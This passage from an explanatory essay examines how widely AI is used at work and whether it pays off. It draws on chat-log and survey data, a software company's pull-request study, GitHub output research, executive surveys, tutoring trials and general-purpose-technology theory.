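| Ten most common tasks in each source | 22.2% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% |

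An analyst would conclude that AI is a tool for building software if they had only Claude's logs, for editing if they had only ChatGPT's, and for research if they had only Copilot's. The correlation between Claude's and Copilot's task shares is just 0.08. The Claude data in the comparison come from the March 2025 release, when computing's share of Claude chats was at its peak, so a newer release might narrow the gap with ChatGPT. It probably wouldn't close it, since computing still made up 34% of Claude chats eight months later.

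### The dispute over chat logs

Bick and colleagues object to more than the choice of supplier. They argue that the share of chats about a task is a poor measure of how many workers use AI for it, because three quantities combine to produce it:

chats about a task = how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats per use

In a hypothetical office of 100 people, five fix software and 50 write letters. Four of the software workers use AI, with 20 chats each a week, and 20 of the letter writers use it, with one chat each a week. Software work accounts for 80 of the 100 weekly chats, but 20 of the 24 AI users are letter writers.

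The number of chats recorded for each use also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI counts every message, while Anthropic counts whole conversations. According to Anthropic's June report, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, but a typical Claude Code session that does so contains a single human prompt. One post can therefore count 13 times as much as another when messages are counted.

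They mainly object to how the companies sort chats into tasks. O*NET describes work by its purpose as well as the activity involved. When an economics professor asks AI to help analyse some data, the matching O*NET entry is researching topics in an area of expertise. A classifier given only the text, without the user's occupation, will probably file the chat under analysing data to identify trends, which O*NET does not list for economics professors. Chats from many occupations therefore end up under a few generic headings. The clearest case is editing, which accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT messages, although only 2.4% of Americans work in occupations for which O*NET lists it as a task. For everyone else, editing is part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract.

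This would explain why the ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the logs but only 22% in the survey. Anthropic's January report puts the top ten at only 24% of chats, but it divides work into more than 3,000 tasks instead of 332, and finer categories make use look less concentrated.

Misfiling between similar tasks can't explain all of the disagreement, because some of it remains when the categories are broader. When Bick and colleagues merged the 332 tasks into nine, the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude rose from 0.38 to 0.94. But the survey's correlation with each of them rose only to a little under 0.6, and its correlation with Copilot rose only from 0.1 to 0.2. The remaining disagreement may come partly from differences in who uses each product.

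Anthropic's survey also supports the critics. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions. Anthropic's explanation, that managers use Claude for things other than managing, is reasonable, and it means that the occupation assigned to a chat can be quite different from the user's job. The two match well for software, however, since people in computing jobs made up roughly 30% of respondents, about the same as computing's share of Claude use. The respondents were volunteers and fairly regular users, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Claude's large computing share comes mostly from people who work in software and is not an artifact of how chats are classified.

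The survey is better than chat logs at recording whose work AI is used for, but worse at recording what AI does. It counts each pairing of a worker and a task once, so a developer who uses AI all day adds no more to a task's total than someone who uses it regularly but briefly. Its figure of 0.1% for editing can't be a fair measure of how much editing people do with AI, and Bick and colleagues note that writing was the most common use in earlier rounds, when its questions covered basic activities. The survey also has vague categories, as chat logs do. Its largest task, directing an organisation's operations, appears in the O*NET entries of occupations that employ 43% of workers.

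*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence by linking ChatGPT messages from company accounts to employees' job titles, which ordinary chat logs lack. It finds that use is broad but uneven within the firms that have adopted ChatGPT, much as the survey does. It covers only one supplier's customers, but this supplier, unlike the earlier one, is not known chiefly for coding.

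### Software's share on each count

Measured by number of users, AI use at work is not concentrated in software engineering. Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 4% of US jobs. Around 80% of workers in those occupations use AI at work, compared with 45% of all workers, so they make up about 7% of workplace AI users. Even if all of them used it, their share would be only about 9%.

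AI adoption varies across firms but is not confined to software. About 60% of computing and publishing establishments use AI, but they would have to make up about a fifth of all US establishments to account for half of those using it, and their actual share is far smaller. The Census figures do support a different complaint, that three-quarters of establishments report no AI use.

The survey's task data suggest that AI use is shallow almost everywhere, including in software. Designing computer systems, the task that dominates Claude's logs, makes up 2% of the AI-assisted work that Americans report.

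Computing jobs' share of AI-assisted hours is less certain, because the published averages don't show how much time programmers spend with AI. If people in computing jobs used AI for a quarter of their working hours, they would account for about 16% of all AI-assisted work time, or 32% if they used it for half.

The best evidence that AI use at work is concentrated in software engineering comes from counts of conversations, but only those on Claude. Counting tokens instead would probably strengthen the case. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic found that building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. One app therefore uses as many tokens as 15 or more explanations, and costs correspondingly more for customers who pay by the token.

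## Does AI pay off outside software, and why is programming different?

Programmers use AI more heavily than most workers, but that doesn't prove AI is worthwhile. Software is a good place to test this because programmers store their work in systems that record every change. Those records show large gains in writing code and much smaller gains in finished products.

### A company that set out to double its output

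In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

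AI may not account for the whole increase. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimate that AI raised output about 1.5-fold at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better models and automated code review could have caused it, or something unrelated to AI, so the true effect lies between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold. Even the lower figure is uncertain. When the researchers estimated a single average jump at adoption, their basic method gave an increase of 42%, while two methods designed for cases where people adopt at different times gave about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They argue that these two methods understate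 an effect that grows with use.

Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first took up AI. Over the next nine months, the heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But productive people may simply have more work to give an AI, so heavy use would not necessarily triple everyone's output.

A public target also tempts people to game it, for example by splitting one pull request into three. He and colleagues found little sign of this, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests that added features roughly doubled, and the number that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

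The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, a change is reversed only after somebody notices a fault, and people were looking less closely. Each reviewer's load doubled, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded to cover 84% of pull requests by the end.

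The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. The cost per pull request therefore rose from roughly $1.60 to $19. That is still small compared with an engineer's pay, so the tool may well have been worth the money. But using the AI supplier's sales to measure the growth in useful output would have overestimated it more than tenfold.

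He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. They also measured pull requests, not sales or profit, and say their checks do not establish the value of the added code.

### How gains shrink between code and product

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed programmers' work from lines of code to published software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to see when developers adopted AI tools. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI.

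Their estimates cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that complete a task on their own. For developers who adopted all three, output compares with what it would have been without them as follows:

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
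| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

The increase is 180% for commits but only 30% for releases. Lines of code are a poor measure of work because an AI can write a long program as easily as a short one, but the gain also shrinks for the measures further down the table.

AI speeds up only part of the work, which explains much of this. Suppose a team spends ten days on each new feature, with four for writing the code and six for deciding what to build, reviewing it and releasing it. If AI makes the writing four times as fast, each feature takes seven days, and the team completes 43% more features a year. If AI wrote the code instantly, each feature would still take six days, so the team could complete at most 67% more.

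Demirer and colleagues built a more general version of this idea, in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. Zero means not at all, and the researchers' estimate is 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, a stage produces:

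output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

A is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, both set to 1 before AI. The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI doubles A and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. After another stage of the same kind, the gain shrinks to 9%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the first stage's output by only 26%.

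Human bottlenecks may be only part of the explanation. A release counts once however much it contains, so 30% more releases could contain more than 30% more useful software. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of demand in four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The data don't show whether many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover the good ones.

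Marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people at companies around the world. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. The savings from such a decision are a loss for the firm that would have sold the software.

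### What firms report

Most firms outside software have no such detailed records, so researchers ask executives instead. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used some form of AI, most often to generate text. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

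About nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on productivity, measured as sales per employee. This is strong evidence against a large effect at most firms, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Americans use AI in only 6.3% of their work hours, so getting 25% more done in those hours would raise total output by about 1.6%. A firm's sales per employee can change by more than that in a year for other reasons, so an executive might not notice the gain. The three-year period also began around ChatGPT's release, long before most firms had agents that could carry out whole tasks.

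The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%. Employees in the United States expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Such forecasts warrant caution, because 32% of respondents to the McKinsey survey in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% in 2026 said that it had.

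In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its impact significant.

Both answers can be true, because if an accountant finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour checking it more carefully, the work is better but the firm's wage bill is the same. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them, since few time their work with and without it.

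The McKinsey results suggest that AI also pays off outside programming. About 41% of respondents whose organisations use AI in supply-chain management reported that it had cut costs there, followed by 38% for service operations and 37% for manufacturing, compared with about 33% for software engineering. Respondents reported higher revenue most often in marketing and sales, at 37%, against 31% for software engineering. These are the respondents' own judgements, and the questions cover AI of all kinds, so some of the savings in factories and warehouses may come from older forecasting systems rather than frontier models.

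### "Zero financial payoff"

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is much harsher. In October 2026 he wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out Slok's evidence. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, but are flat across the other 493 or so companies in the S&P 500 share index. Slok also sees no boost from AI in a Federal Reserve measure of economy-wide productivity.

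Flat margins could mean that AI did nothing for these firms, or that competition passed the gains on to customers. Suppose every firm in an industry sells a product for $100 that costs $90 to make. AI lowers the cost by $5, and competition then lowers the price by $5. Each firm still earns $10 per sale, and the customer keeps the entire saving. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence that AI did little, because revenue per worker should rise if fewer people can do the same work, though falling prices could also hide part of that rise.

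The comparison also doesn't separate software from other work. The 493 include large software companies such as Oracle and Salesforce, which employ many programmers, while the Magnificent Seven include Nvidia, which profits from AI mainly by selling chips. Slok himself noted earlier, in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (2026), that the boom was visible in the margins of AI's sellers, not its buyers. The sellers' high profits are weak evidence of how much AI helps anyone write software.

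That note also gave margins for individual industries outside technology. Margins had halved in health care since 2015 and were stuck near 6% in consumer staples and 8% in consumer discretionary goods, while energy and materials had lost most of their gains from 2022 and 2023. But much of the decline in health care could have happened before ChatGPT existed, and energy margins follow the price of oil. Slok's figures include no estimate of what margins would have been without AI, so they can rule out a boost large enough to stand out from everything else that affects profits, but not a smaller one.

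Slok also says that mainstream companies are cutting their spending on tokens. But in the McKinsey survey, which closed in June, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year. Firms may have changed their minds over the summer, or they may be cutting waste while raising the total budget. Neither would be surprising, since some firms don't know what they are getting. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) describes a dinner for human-resources executives at which one guest had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of the value it had created. Inferring value from sales assumes that buyers know what a purchase is worth, and this company evidently did not.

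Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, is more optimistic. Lichtenberg reports that Hatzius expects AI investment to pay off eventually in productivity and profits. Hatzius also sees clearer signs that AI's effects are spreading beyond technology companies. In American industries outside manufacturing, employment has grown more slowly where more firms use AI. This is only a correlation, and industries that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, but it is some evidence against the claim that AI is having no effect outside tech.

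### Customer support and teaching

Customer support offers better evidence of a gain outside programming. Fortune (2026) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson of more than 5,000 support agents, in which AI assistance made them 14% more productive per hour. The work resembles programming in some ways, because much of it is done in text on a screen and the company can see whether the customer's problem was solved.

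In customer support and writing, less experienced workers benefit most from AI, as He and colleagues note in their survey of earlier research. A study in Science of about 160,000 developers found the reverse in programming. Novices used AI more, but the productivity gains went to seasoned developers, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. One possible reason is that an AI's suggested replies give customer support agents knowledge that good agents already have, whereas suggested code helps most if the programmer can spot what is wrong with it. However, He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers at their company.

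Call centres also show why employment is a poor measure of payoff. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The timing fits the spread of chatbots but doesn't show how much of the fall they caused.

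Yet outsourcing is still growing in the Philippines, where the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes back-office and technology work as well as call centres, so the two trends don't strictly conflict. AI could also be moving jobs between countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. Online shopping offers a precedent, as Brynjolfsson found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If Harrington is right, AI can be useful to call-centre companies even while they hire more people.

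Three randomised trials of AI in teaching, reported in 2026, had conflicting results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than pupils there typically gain in a year, and would lift an average pupil past about another 10% of the class. Stronger pupils gained most.

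Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy learning website with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom opened the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the website without it. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

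The trials differ in country, age group, software and measure of learning, so comparing them can't show why their results disagree. The results plausibly depend on how the tool is used. The largest gain came where a teacher led the sessions, and an AI tutor can't do much for pupils who ignore it. Students who use one to get through assignments may learn less than they would have on their own, which could explain the university result, though this is a guess.

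### What models can do and what firms get from them

Disappointing results at a firm could mean that the models aren't good enough or that the firm uses them badly. To tell which, someone has to give the models real work and judge the results as an employer would. The research group Epoch AI tried this with its own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards the group applies to human work.

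In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI ability. None met the standard the group sets for its employees.

A score of 65% does not mean that a model can replace 65% of an employee, because a person must still check all of a report that has the right structure but a wrong number somewhere. A model that falls short of an employee can still save one several hours, so the test does not rule out a benefit to firms. It does suggest that better management alone would not let companies give whole office jobs to current models. Epoch is a small organisation whose staff do unusual research, so its results may not apply to an insurance office.

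Hong and colleagues also explain why models can do well on standard tests but disappoint at work. Test designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. Real work requires the model to gather context and handle complications that the tests leave out.

### Why programming might be different

People who think programming is a special case usually argue that code is easy to check, its context is already digital, mistakes are easy to undo, and programmers can choose their tools. The evidence is strongest for the importance of context and of the steps people carry out around a task. Some indirect evidence supports the importance of easy checking, but the roles of easily undone mistakes and free choice of tools are mostly conjecture.

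Programming may be different because a programmer can run code and find out in seconds whether it works, while a lawyer has no comparable test for a contract. Demirer and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the gains are largest at the stages where a machine can test the work and smallest where people decide whether to release it. But the same pattern would appear if AI tools did more at the early stages for some other reason. None of the studies compares tasks that differ only in how easy they are to check.

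Running code is also only a partial test, because it can show that a program does what its author intended, but not that the intention was sensible or that anyone wants the result. At the company that He and colleagues studied, someone still had to understand the code, and pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same author.

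The explanation from context can be tested more directly. Much of what an AI needs to know about a program is in the program itself, while an office's most important rules may be known only to a few long-serving employees. If this matters, AI should help less with old software, where the reasons for past decisions are more likely to be forgotten. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in collections of code that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

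In both cases, the programmers worked for the same company, had the same tools, and could run the code. Being able to check the work is therefore not enough to produce a large gain. But the newer code also used more modern programming languages and frameworks, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of those from the effect of the code's age. He and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which experienced developers working on mature open-source projects were 19% slower with AI. That experiment used tools from early 2025, so today's tools might do better.

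Demirer and colleagues say that code also suits language models because it is highly structured and there is a great deal of it to learn from. This probably explains why software was among the first uses of these models. It is less clear how much it explains today's difference between programming and other work, because models have also learned from vast amounts of ordinary prose.

Mistakes in code are often easy to undo, because version-control software stores each change and lets a programmer reverse it. In other work, a mistake may be final, or somebody may have to pay for it. Peck reports that banks worry about having to compensate a customer if a rogue agent buys something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told her that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". His account is believable, but it is one consultant's impression, and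 his firm gains business when companies struggle with AI. Some software mistakes also do permanent harm. If a change to the code exposes customers' medical records, reversing it doesn't undo the exposure.

Private data and regulation may similarly hold back AI. The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond"…* reports Slok's argument that privacy requirements and the need to overhaul procedures will delay gains in health care, banking, energy, pharmaceuticals and manufacturing. Bick and colleagues suggested confidentiality as one reason medical secretaries and bank tellers use AI less than predicted. Neither tested the idea by comparing similar workers under different rules. Regulation also doesn't prevent every use. In the McKinsey survey, health-care organisations were second only to technology companies in building software instead of buying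 it, though only 47 respondents came from health care.

Programmers may also benefit because they choose their own tools. At the company He and colleagues studied, output barely moved when the chief technology officer announced the target, but rose as individual developers took up AI and used it more. However, early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so their success may be due to who they were rather than their freedom to choose. A fair test would assign some workers a tool and let similar workers choose one.

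Software also needs human work before and after the AI's contribution, and Demirer and colleagues give this as the reason most of the gain is lost there. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that AI had sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. If the need for human work is the main obstacle, firms will gain most when they reorganise the work around the tool. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful AI users in the McKinsey survey said they had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of other respondents.

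That comparison rests on 92 respondents, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of reorganisation. Well-run companies may also be better at both redesigning their work and making money from AI, without the redesign causing the profit. The software company shows more directly that reorganisation can have drawbacks. It kept up with the large amount of new code largely by letting machines review what people no longer had time to read.

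## Does narrow use today mean that AI is not a general-purpose technology?

If firms benefit from AI only after reorganising their work, small gains outside software could mean either that larger gains are still to come or that there is little to gain. Economists who expect larger gains often call AI a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea in a 1995 paper on such "engines of growth". Their criteria are wide use, continued improvement and further invention in the industries that use the technology. The steam engine, the electric motor and the computer chip are standard examples.

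None of these criteria requires wide use at the start. Narrow use today is therefore compatible with AI being a general-purpose technology, but we would also see narrow use if AI were only a very good programming tool.

### Why inventors and users wait for each other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's central point is that inventors and users of a technology depend on each other's investment, and this applies to AI companies and their customers too. A hospital gains more from redesigning its record-keeping around AI if the models are good, and an AI company gains more from improving its models if hospitals are ready to use them.

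Suppose an AI company could spend $60 million on making a model reliable with medical records, and a hospital chain could spend $60 million on reorganising those records. If both invest, the benefit is $200 million. The price of the service splits this equally, so each side makes a profit of $40 million. If only one invests, the benefit is $40 million, and the side that invested gets half, leaving it with a net loss of $40 million. Each will invest if it expects the other to, but not otherwise, so both may wait for years even though investing would earn them a combined profit of $80 million.

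A contract could solve the problem for one hospital chain, but an AI company can't sign contracts with every future user, many of whom don't yet know how they would use AI. Hospitals' payments also help to fund better models, which benefit law firms and schools, and no hospital counts that benefit when it decides how much to invest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that a market left to itself invests too little and too late in a general-purpose technology. With ordinary goods, by contrast, trades that create value go ahead without help.

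AI companies and their backers don't seem to be waiting to invest. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that investment in American data centres will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger boom relative to the economy than railways, electrification or telecommunications. If anyone is holding back, it is probably the users. But the size of the investment only reflects what investors expect, and they may be wrong.

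### How electricity changed factories

The usual precedent for a slow start is the electrification of American factories. David and Wright (1999) describe it in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, using total factor productivity, or output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In manufacturing, this grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

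Before electricity, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many factories added electric motors to this system, and each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. Owners had little reason to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914.

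In the 1920s, firms built new plants in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, the buildings could be lighter and single-storey. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster, and they could alter one department without stopping the others. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is arguably still at the earlier stage, when factories used electric motors to turn their existing shafts.

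David and Wright attribute only part of the rise in productivity to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which also raised productivity.

Another weakness of the precedent is that economists study electricity because it succeeded. Lists of general-purpose technologies leave out inventions that spread slowly and then had little effect, so they can't show how often a slow start leads to a boom. The lists may also include too many technologies. David and Wright found one that ran from the waterwheel to lasers, and worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

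### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the standard way of calculating productivity growth:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are each input's share of income. Whatever growth the inputs don't explain counts as higher productivity. However, national accounts treat a new machine as an investment but miss much of what firms spend on new procedures and training.

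Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI. Measured output falls to 90, although the firm has built something of value. If the redesign succeeds and all 100 workers then make 115 units a day, measured productivity is 28% above its low point but only 15% above where it began. On a graph, the fall followed by a larger rise looks roughly like a J.

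During the redesign, the statistics understate productivity because the ten workers count as an input but the new procedures don't count as output. Later, the statistics overstate productivity because the procedures help produce the 115 units but don't count as capital.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate these hidden assets from share prices. If investors value a firm at $150 million and its buildings and machines would cost $100 million to replace, some of the $50 million difference may reflect procedures and trained staff. They calculate that counting the hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official level. That figure concerns earlier computing, not generative AI. The method also assumes that investors value companies correctly. If they are overvaluing AI companies now, the method would count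 the excess value as hidden assets.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of invention. One kind, such as the light bulb, makes people more productive as it spreads, but the gains stop once every workplace has it. If such an invention raises output per hour by 5% over ten years, it adds about half a percentage point a year to growth for that decade and nothing afterwards, though output per hour stays 5% higher.

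The dynamo, which generates electricity, raised growth for longer because it kept improving and prompted other inventions, such as new factory layouts. The microscope made research more productive. Such a tool, which Baily and his colleagues call an "invention in the method of invention", can keep raising growth by making later discoveries easier.

Their updated article from spring 2026, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, concludes that generative AI is probably like both the dynamo and the microscope. The abstract calls the evidence "suggestive", which seems right because the evidence is much stronger on some criteria than on others.

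The case for calling AI a general-purpose technology is strongest on continued improvement. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A graphics chip that cost $299 in 2024 could do about 50 times as much computing as one that cost $349 in 2007.

The evidence of spread is more mixed. Baily and colleagues cite job advertisements as well as surveys of firms and workers. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector, which includes much of the software industry, mentioned AI skills, compared with 7% across all sectors. Baily and colleagues also use Claude's logs to argue that adoption is still concentrated, but those logs overstate the concentration because Claude attracts so many programmers.

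Examples of further inventions include coding agents, agents that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims, and Nvidia software that helps robots map their surroundings. Most of these come from technology companies, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criterion concerns invention in the industries that use the technology. Baily and his colleagues offer fewer examples of, say, an insurer or a hospital finding the equivalent of the single-storey factory. They accept that it is an open question whether firms will make the necessary changes.

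Researchers can use generative AI to repair flawed images, find patterns in large collections of text, draft papers and help build "digital twins", simulations that can replace some physical experiments. The statistics on its effects are weak. An index of American AI patents rose by about 50%, and patents in areas close to generative AI, such as language processing, rose further. But the overall index began climbing in 2018 and had reached its new level by 2019, well before ChatGPT. The index also counts patents on AI, rather than inventions made with its help.

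Actual discoveries are better evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say AI already appears to be speeding up research. They cite what they call the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the use of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. These results make the comparison with the microscope more convincing, but they don't show how much AI will add to economic output, or when.

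Even a general-purpose technology might not speed up growth. Baily and his colleagues point out that earlier digital technologies, including older forms of machine learning, already contribute to the growth trend. If the contribution from those technologies is fading, generative AI must replace it before it can raise growth above its recent rate.

### How narrow use limits estimates of growth

For an invention like the light bulb, narrow use puts a low ceiling on the gain. Economists often estimate it with a rule associated with Charles Hulten:

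economy-wide gain ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving

Here is the calculation for software alone and for office work broadly. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates:

| Work affected | Share of output | Average cost saving | Economy-wide gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| Office work broadly | 40% | 10% | 4.0% |

Over ten years, the gain from software work adds about 0.16 percentage points a year to growth, and the gain from office work adds about 0.4 points. The gain from office work is two and a half times as large, although AI saves four times as much on each dollar of software work. Even if AI made software work free, the gain under the rule would be only 4%.

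The rule works best for small savings. If software became very cheap, people might use far more of it, and the gain would be larger than the rule predicts. The gain would be smaller if other steps, such as deciding what to build, slowed everything down.

The best-known low estimate for AI comes from the same kind of calculation. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect roughly 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut their cost by around 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade.

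Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in 2024 using the same framework, but with more optimistic guesses about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. Their middle estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much, so the result depends heavily on these guesses.

Later surveys support larger inputs than Acemoglu's. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a running review of the research, describes a 2025 calculation by the St. Louis Federal Reserve, which found that generative AI might have raised output per hour by as much as 1.1% to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. That would already be close to Acemoglu's total for ten years. But the calculation relies on workers' own estimates of the time they save, which can be badly wrong. In the experiment where experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI, they believed afterwards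 that it had made them 20% faster.

A different reply is that the rule counts only savings on work that people already do. It leaves out new products and faster science, which are the main reasons for comparing AI with the dynamo or the microscope. Acemoglu set aside AI's effects on science because he didn't expect large ones within ten years. That assumption looks weaker after results such as the one on Navier–Stokes, although a proof adds nothing to output until somebody finds a use for it.

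If AI is like the light bulb, its concentration in software would keep the total gain small. If it is like the dynamo, the calculation covers only the first round of gains, and the size of later gains depends on inventions that nobody can yet model.

### What the national figures show

American national accounts have no separate line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, infers AI's effects from differences between industries. In the main model, AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

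AI affects GDP both when companies build data centres and when people use the models to get more done. The effect of construction is easier to see. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. An American company that buys a $10,000 server from abroad adds $10,000 to investment, but the national accounts subtract $10,000 for the import.

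Rising share prices have also encouraged people to spend. Together, the construction and the stock-market boom have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, Furman calculates, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. These figures come from a Federal Reserve model, and he warns that it is just one model.

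None of this measures whether AI is useful. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone will need it. Furman deliberately leaves any gains from using AI out of his estimates. He sees some signs of such gains, but calls them "debatable and not large".

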